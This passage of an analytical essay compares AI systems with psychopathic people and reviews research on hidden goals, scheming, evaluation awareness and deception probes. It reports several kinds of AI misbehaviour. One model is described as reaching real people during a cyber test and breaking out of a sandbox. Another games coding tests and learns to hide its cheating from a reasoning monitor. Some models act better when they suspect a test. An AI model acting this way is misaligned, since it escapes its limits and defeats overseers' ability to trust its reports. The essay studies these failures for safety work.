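For predicting behavior, the reason for the missing emotion matters more. Briefly's *Are AIs Really Psychopaths?* quotes a reply to Nerantzi in Psychology Today, which grants that the comparison seems sensible at first. The reply describes a psychopath as someone who knows the rule against pushing an elderly woman out of a line but doesn't feel that breaking it is wrong, and an AI system as something that makes moral choices by applying rules people gave it. That description of AI fits a hand-programmed car better than a system that learned its behavior from examples, which is the kind whose goals are hard to know.

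*Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that a being without feelings could still have a sense of justice, including an effective desire to act on it. If so, showing that an AI system feels nothing would not show that it is amoral.

*The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that an AI system's empathy would be a simulation like a psychopath's and that no ethical system can last without real feeling. It also quotes Lo and Ross, who call a language model "inherently sociopathic" compared with a typical person. The paper relies partly on brain scans of psychopathic people, but Meffert's experiment, in which participants were told to empathize, gives reason to doubt that such scans show a permanent lack of feeling.

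This dispute matters less for safety than it seems to. Compassion and guilt are much of what keeps people from harming others, so their absence is a warning sign. But an AI system might treat people well for some other reason, or treat them badly despite having feelings.

### Where concern comes from

Steven Byrnes, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), gives the comparison a more specific basis. He is writing about a hypothetical "brain-like" AI that would learn from rewards much as a brain does, not about today's language models. He thinks people become kind partly because of two innate drives. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy, and "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend admires you.

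A brain-like AI would have built-in motives for compassion only if programmers wrote them into its reward function, and nobody yet knows how to do that. Byrnes expects an AI without them to be a "ruthless sociopath" that lies and hides what it has done whenever this raises its reward. He also cites high-functioning sociopaths as evidence that a brain can be intelligent without any built-in motive for compassion.

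Sympathy alone would not be enough, because a system that cared only about pleasure might put everyone on a heroin drip. Byrnes hopes that something like Approval Reward would add honesty and respect for other people's wishes, but he is unsure that it would last. In a debate he stages, a pessimist says that people stay honest because they can imagine getting caught, so an AI powerful enough never to get caught would have no reason to be honest. An optimist replies that people also take pride in being honest when no one is watching. If the pessimist is right, even an AI with ordinary human drives could become dangerous once it had enough power.

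Other researchers think AI systems need different additions. Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* describes work at the University of Southern California and suggests that a sense of personal vulnerability may help. Evidence from humans gives little support to a simple version of this idea, since fearless people are about as empathetic as others.

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope drew a more hopeful lesson from human learning in a 2022 essay. Most children come to care about particular people and pets, although their genes can't contain information about those individuals. A learning process that starts from fairly crude rewards can therefore produce real concern, and AI researchers could study how. On this view, ordinary people are better evidence than psychopaths about what learning tends to produce. Byrnes studies ordinary people for much the same reason, but he expects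 such concern to depend on innate drives that an AI system would lack.

Unlike Byrnes's hypothetical AI, language models first learn from a vast amount of human writing. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), argues that this probably gives them concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, which makes those concepts more likely to guide what they do. Evolution, by contrast, could not make people aim directly at spreading their genes, because until recently nobody had that concept.

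Carlsmith also thinks that many people who worry about AI treat a model's bad behavior in a new situation as a sign that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behavior in a new situation as a sign that it is easy. He was about to start a job at the AI company Anthropic when he wrote this, though he said he was speaking only for himself.

Psychopathic people pose a difficulty for the argument from human text. They grow up surrounded by human language and can typically explain why cruelty is wrong, but the explanation doesn't move them. Carlsmith accepts that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it, and claims only that early understanding makes the motive more likely. Psychopathy is consistent with that claim, but it contradicts the stronger claim that understanding human values is enough to be motivated by them.

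Carlsmith also doubts that a safe system needs humanlike motives. He thinks it mainly needs to refuse options such as deceiving people or seizing power in every dangerous situation it actually faces. An image classifier can be reliable without seeing the way people do, and a callous accountant can likewise be scrupulously honest. But he thinks strange motives would make a system harder to predict in new situations, and he calls depending on such a system extremely dangerous once it is smarter than people. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives a similarly positive assessment of current models but raises concerns about later ones. It argues that alignment would be fairly easy if developers only had to train away bad behavior they could readily detect.

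### Where people and AI systems differ

A deceptively aligned system has a goal that it hides. Callous people lack a response that most people have, but this doesn't mean they have a plan to hide. Of the three kinds of mask described earlier, only the schemer's involves deliberate concealment. The surgeon Le Scouarnec, who wrote down what he was hiding, resembles a deceptive AI more closely than most people with high psychopathy scores do.

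The threats they face also differ. A manager on probation may lose his job, but his boss can't directly change his goals the way training can change an AI system's. Hubinger and colleagues note that the threat to a system might instead be that its developers will never select it, which is closer to a job applicant's position. These differences don't undermine step 2 of the argument, because calculation can produce good behavior in either case. Step 3 gives less support than it first appears to, since many of the people it relies on weren't calculating.

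Callousness also has a different origin in people than it would in an AI system. It is partly inherited and can appear by age three, so later rewards and punishments may act on a child who is already callous. Training shapes an AI system's dispositions directly, so it could build in concern for others, or remove a bad goal before the system knows enough to protect it. Carlsmith points out that until a system understands its situation, training will penalize a schemer's goal whenever that goal lowers the score.

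But training exerts no pressure to remove a goal that has always raised the score, like the curiosity in Cotra's drug-design example. Step 1 therefore holds too, although "rewards" is too weak a word for a process that rebuilds the system. We can't use the human case to estimate how often training will fail to produce concern, because callous people became callous in another way.

An AI system might eventually also be able to change its own dispositions. *Against Coercion* (2026) describes a hypothetical "Psychopathy Pill" that would make people stop caring about babies, and raises the question of why a self-improving AI would not take the digital equivalent. Most people would presumably refuse the pill because they care about babies now. A system that cared about people would have the same reason to refuse, but one that saw its good behavior as an obstacle would have a reason to accept.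 If a system could modify itself, it would therefore matter more whether it cared about people or behaved well only out of calculation, even if both kinds of system had behaved identically until then.

Impulsiveness has exposed many psychopathic people, but an AI system may not be impulsive, and Nerantzi's comparison already leaves that trait out. Suppose a quarter of the systems a developer might end up with have a hidden goal (the numbers here are invented). The developer gives one system 500 independent tests, and it passes them all, as a system with good values always would.

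| Chance that a system with a hidden goal slips in any one test | Chance that it passes all 500 | Chance that the system that passed has a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 17% |
| Never | 100% | 25% |

A man as reckless as Cleckley's patient Max belongs in the first row, where a long good record is excellent evidence, while a patient and competent schemer belongs in the last row, where the same record is no evidence. Step 4 is therefore stronger for a system that rarely slips than for most psychopathic people. But even a schemer that isn't impulsive could slip by making a mistake. Carlsmith suggests putting systems under time pressure, which makes it harder to do the extra reasoning that scheming requires well.

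Developers can also run tests that would be impossible with a person. They can restart the same system thousands of times, vary a single detail and compare the results, whereas a job applicant can't repeat an interview with no memory of the first one. They can also examine the system's internal workings. This difference weakens the argument most, because step 4 concerns only good behavior, and developers don't have to rely on that alone. Still, repeating nearly the same test 500 times is much less informative than assumed in the table, because a system that hides its goal once will probably hide it every time.

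Copying also has a disadvantage. Most of a psychopathic employee's colleagues are not psychopathic, and some of them may notice and object. But if a company runs a million copies of a system with a hidden goal, every copy has that goal. Hubinger and colleagues describe a scenario by the researcher Paul Christiano in which many such systems stop cooperating at about the same time, after society has come to depend on them.

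The last difference is that we know roughly how common psychopathy is in people, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI systems. Only around 1% of people are psychopathic in the strict sense, so it usually makes sense to trust a polite stranger even though his politeness reveals little. Cotra reports that optimists think saints may be the easiest kind of system for training to find, while pessimists think schemers are. The human rate can't settle that disagreement, because it reflects human genes and upbringing. A developer who trusts a well-behaved system as readily as a well-behaved stranger is therefore assuming, without any measurement, that hidden goals are rare.

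## Testing what lies behind an AI system's good behavior

Developers can't yet say how common hidden goals are, but they can test individual systems. The easiest method is to ask the system about itself. Developers can also watch what it does or examine the network's internal activity, which is roughly what researchers attempt with brain scans in people. Several recent experiments use human questionnaires about the dark triad (psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism), so their results are fairly easy to compare with results from people.

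### Asking the model

Job applicants tend to describe themselves more favorably on personality questionnaires than they would in private. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, tested whether language models do the same. They gave seven models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.3, about 1,000 short scenarios for each dark triad trait. Each scenario had four possible responses, two typical of someone high in the trait and two typical of someone low in it. A model's score was the share of scenarios in which it picked a high-trait response.

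The models answered the same scenarios after different introductions. One described the answers as private and free from judgment. Another described a selection process for a job at a psychological treatment center, and a third described a court assessing whether the model was ready to return to society. Two more made dark traits look useful, for example in a manager who would have to make decisions that hurt employees. None of these introductions included instructions on how to answer.

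In the treatment-center version, all seven models lowered their psychopathy scores, and most also lowered their Machiavellianism and narcissism scores. The effects were smaller and less consistent in the court version, where two models' psychopathy scores went up. For the management job, most models raised their Machiavellianism and narcissism scores. When Popa and colleagues explicitly told the models to seem ruthless for that job, most of these scores rose by more than 70 percentage points.

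Caring answers suit a treatment center, so the models may have produced this pattern by fitting their answers to the setting rather than by trying to impress anyone. Popa and colleagues also used only one wording for each situation, so some of the differences could come from the phrasing.

There is also no reason to treat the "private" answers as the true ones. The promise of privacy is just another part of the prompt, and developers train models to give considerate answers in private conversations too. Most psychopathy scores were close to zero even in the private version, so they had little room to fall.

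A model that scored near zero on callousness after every introduction would describe itself consistently, but it might still behave differently when given a task. In people, a high callousness score is more informative than a low one because few applicants would fake a high one. That doesn't hold for language models, since one sentence of instructions can produce a very high score.

### Building callous models

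A test for callousness is more convincing if it can pick out a system that researchers have deliberately made callous. They call such a system a model organism, after the animals biologists breed to study a disease. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *“Dark Triad” Model Organisms of Misalignment*, made 56 models by giving seven existing ones a small amount of extra training (fine-tuning). They trained half toward dark traits and half away from them.

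The training material consisted only of statements from personality questionnaires, each paired with whichever answer, "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree," gave the more extreme score. The set for Machiavellianism had only 36 statements. The researchers then gave the models a different dark triad questionnaire, an empathy questionnaire, 20 moral dilemmas and a game with three chances to gain by lying.

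| | Before fine-tuning | Trained on psychopathy | Trained on all three traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy score (1 to 5) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Accepted harm that had little benefit | 22% | 50% | 44% |
| Accepted harm that had a large benefit | 50% | 71% | 72% |
| Lies told, out of 3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

The models had learned only to agree or disagree with statements, but their choices in the dilemmas and the game also changed. Judging by their own answers, those trained on psychopathy kept their cognitive empathy, the ability to tell what someone else feels.

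Lulla and colleagues also tested 318 people and conclude that the models closely mirrored them. For psychopathy, the match is weaker than this suggests. Among the people, the best predictors of a high psychopathy score were answers to the empathy questionnaire, along with sex and age. Results from the dilemmas and the lying game did not improve the prediction, though the models' results on both changed clearly. The researchers also point out that narcissistic people and narcissistic models both lied more. But their statistical model for human narcissism did slightly worse on new data than guessing the average score for everyone.

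These tests record what a model writes about how it would act, so they resemble questionnaires more than observations of behavior. The dark models are also easy to detect, because nothing in their training gave them a reason to hide their traits. Prisoners with long records are easier to identify than successful psychopaths for a similar reason. A developer whose new model gave none of these dark answers could conclude that it had not picked up an openly callous persona, but a model that behaved well to protect a hidden goal would give the same answers.

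### Watching a model at work

Realistic tasks reveal more. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. The testers had left its internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low," citing incidents in cybersecurity tests.

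Conduct like this shows that a model will break rules, but not why. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic was "fairly confident" that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, behaved badly because it was trying to finish the user's task, not because it had an unrelated hidden goal. That would make the model more like Cotra's sycophant than her schemer. If it resembled its successor, Mythos 5, it also knew the rules it was breaking. Anthropic examined Mythos 5's internal activity during reckless actions and found signs that the model recognized them as transgressions. Knowing a rule did not reliably make Mythos 5 follow it, and the same is true of many psychopathic people.

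Evaluation awareness, an AI system's recognition that it may be in a test, makes its good behavior harder to interpret. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test in 96% of cases in one alignment evaluation.

Anthropic's own figure for the same model, 43%, measures something narrower. According to cheema's LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity went through each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored the signs of test awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the awareness was connected to a particular choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave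 little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction, and cheema argues readers need this to know how far to trust the audit.

A worst-case calculation shows why it matters how much a model's behavior changes when it suspects a test. In tests in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The figure for Mythos 5 was 39%, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Suppose Mythos 5.2 never used outside files or credentials when it suspected a test. Its rate in the remaining scenarios would be 5.4% if it suspected a test in 43% of scenarios, and 78% if it suspected one in 96%.

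Nobody has shown that the model behaves this way, and the 43% and 96% come from other tests. The true rate may well be near 3%, in which case the model really has improved a lot. But a model that behaves very differently outside tests could also produce the same test result.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that measured the effect directly. Peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In some runs, peralice added a line at the start saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how AI agents behave. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without that line and in 7% with it. For Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%.

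This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result also has two possible explanations. The model may behave better when it expects someone to check, as the schemer would. Or the extra line may have drawn the model's attention to its conduct, much as the instruction to empathize did for the psychopathic offenders in Meffert's study. A third set of runs, with a line that asks for honest work but doesn't mention measurement, could help separate these explanations. If that line reduced shortcuts just as much, the model would look less like the schemer and more like the man with dormant concern.

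A clean record in behavioral tests therefore shows how a model acts when it may believe it is being tested. It would show much more if the developer also demonstrated that the model acts the same way whether or not it believes this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "very unlikely" that the company has failed to notice severe and pervasive misalignment. It bases this partly on tests and partly on experience with earlier models and with training runs designed to produce bad behavior. One limitation the report lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

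### Reading the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. Developers can catch a plan that appears in the reasoning, but how well this works depends on what they have trained the model to write.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI describe training a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. Its reasoning often revealed the cheating, so a second model that read the reasoning could catch much of it. The researchers then penalized reasoning that showed an intention to cheat. This prevented some of the cheating, but the model also learned to cheat without mentioning it, and continued to do so at a substantial rate. Anyone who judged the model by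 its reasoning alone would have overestimated how much its conduct had improved. Baker and colleagues recommend that developers avoid putting strong pressure of this kind on their models' reasoning.

Training lowered the score of reasoning that mentioned cheating, so the model produced less of it. This could happen without the model planning to deceive anyone. Men in a prison program that punished them for admitting to hostile thoughts would probably make fewer admissions too, whatever they were thinking.

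Other models' reasoning has also differed from what they did. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* reports tests of whether models would continue an attempt to compromise research. In the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning and output disagreed 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

If an AI system's written reasoning contains no sign of a bad plan, that is fairly good evidence that the system has no such plan, provided the task is too hard to do without writing things down and the developers have never penalized such signs. If they have, the signs may be missing only because of the penalty.

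### Changing the network from inside

Researchers can look inside the network instead of relying on what the model writes. A language model's internal activity consists of thousands of numbers at each step. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks this activity into components called features, many of which become active around a recognizable theme. Researchers can then turn a feature up while the model is answering and see what changes. Brain scans of psychopathic people only show which activity goes along with a trait, so they don't allow this kind of test.

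Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, used this method on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. They used two approaches to find features connected with the dark triad. First, the model answered 140 questionnaire items twice, once as a manipulative character and once as a kind one, and the researchers picked the three features that differed most between the two sets of answers. Second, they searched the features' text labels for words such as "narcissistic." The two approaches produced completely different features.

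The researchers tested the altered model with a dark triad questionnaire, 12 written scenarios about everyday choices, and moral dilemmas. For comparison, they also turned down the first set of features and, separately, instructed the unaltered model to be Machiavellian.

| | Dark choices in scenarios (1 to 5) | Dark traits in self-report (1 to 5) | Accepted harm that had little benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
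| Unaltered model | 1.38 | 2.56 | 20% |
| Features found by comparing answers, turned up | 2.15 | 3.31 | 48% |
| The same features, turned down | 1.33 | 2.51 | 40% |
| Features found by label, turned up | 1.33 | 2.96 | 46% |
| Instructed to be Machiavellian | 4.83 | 4.66 | 40% |

Turning up the features found by comparison made the model more willing to claim credit for a team's work or report a colleague's mistake for its own advantage. Its callousness score on an empathy questionnaire rose from 1.77 to 3.73 out of 5, while its cognitive empathy score fell only slightly, from 3.92 to 3.50. Psychopathic people have a similar profile, since they can usually recognize other people's feelings without being moved by them.

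In Berg and Lulla's scenarios, the average choice moved by less than one point on a five-point scale, far less than a simple instruction moved it. They report this as an effect of more than 10 standard deviations, a figure that is so large because they used the standard deviation between repeated runs of the same model, which hardly differed. They also write that the three features together did more than the sum of their separate effects, but their figures show that they did slightly less (0.77 points, against a sum of 0.85).

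The features found by label changed how the model described itself but not its choices in the scenarios. The model also accepted more harm in the dilemmas, but it did so after every change the researchers made, even when they turned the dark features down. The dilemmas may therefore show mainly that something had disturbed the model. These results are a warning for anyone who wants to check a model by watching a feature called "narcissistic," because the label may describe a topic rather than a motive.

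### Is deception separate from callousness?

Berg and Lulla found that none of this made the model more deceptive. They suggest that developers have trained models especially hard against lying, so a model can become more callous without becoming more deceptive. If so, a test for lying could miss a callous model, just as a polygraph can miss a callous person.

Part of the researchers' evidence is weak. In one game, the model could gain by misleading another player, but its answers never changed, even when the researchers told it to be manipulative, so the game was probably a poor test of deception. Follow-up checks suggested that the model just tended to recommend the second option.

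Two of the 12 scenarios are better evidence. In one, the model could hide a defect from someone buying a car, and in the other, it could let a colleague take the blame for its own mistake. The instructed model must have chosen deception in both, because it could not have averaged 4.83 otherwise. Altering the features left both scores at the minimum. But these are only two questions put to one model, and Lulla and colleagues' fine-tuned models, some built on the same Llama model, lied more often on average.

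An examiner who found all three dark features inactive could conclude that the model was probably not relying on them at that moment, but callous choices might still come from other parts of the network. Amplifying a feature shows that it can produce a behavior, but not that the behavior usually comes from that feature.

### Finding a goal that someone planted

The most direct way to test an inspection method is to hide something and see whether inspectors can find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated scoring system in its training would reward, even when that meant odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

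Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Those three had access to the network and its training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model, as an ordinary customer would. This suggests that access matters a lot, though with only four teams, skill or luck could also explain the difference. The game also didn't include a model without a hidden objective, so it can't show how often auditors would report one that doesn't exist.

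Automated auditors have done less well. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an AI system investigate the same model. A single investigation identified the hidden objective 13% of the time, and the rate rose to 42% when another system combined the findings of many investigations. At those rates, finding nothing was little reassurance, though the tools and the systems using them have since improved.

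Suppose a quarter of the models a developer might produce have a hidden goal, and an audit never flags a model without one. If the audit finds 42% of hidden goals, a model that passes still has a 16% chance of having one. If it finds 75%, like the human teams, the chance is about 8%. Both figures assume that a goal that arose in training is as easy to find as one that researchers planted. It could be harder, because researchers plant goals they can describe in a sentence, while training may produce one that nobody would think to look for.

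Other researchers look for signs of deception itself. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a simple statistical detector, on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B for examples of honest and dishonest answers. They tested it on more realistic cases, such as a model that concealed insider trading. When set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe detected 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

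No measurement of the human body or brain comes close to that accuracy, but deception may be rare enough for the base rate to matter here too. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a million responses would contain 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch about 97 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 honest ones, so only about one flagged response in a hundred would be deceptive. A developer can check all the flagged responses more easily than an employer can investigate thousands of applicants, because the follow-up can be another automated test and nobody loses a job over a false alarm.

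When a deception probe doesn't flag a response, that is good evidence that the response contains no deception of the kinds in the probe's training and test examples. It is much weaker evidence about the model's goals. A model with a bad goal could answer a thousand questions honestly because none of them gave it a reason to lie, and the probe would be correct not to flag any of the answers.
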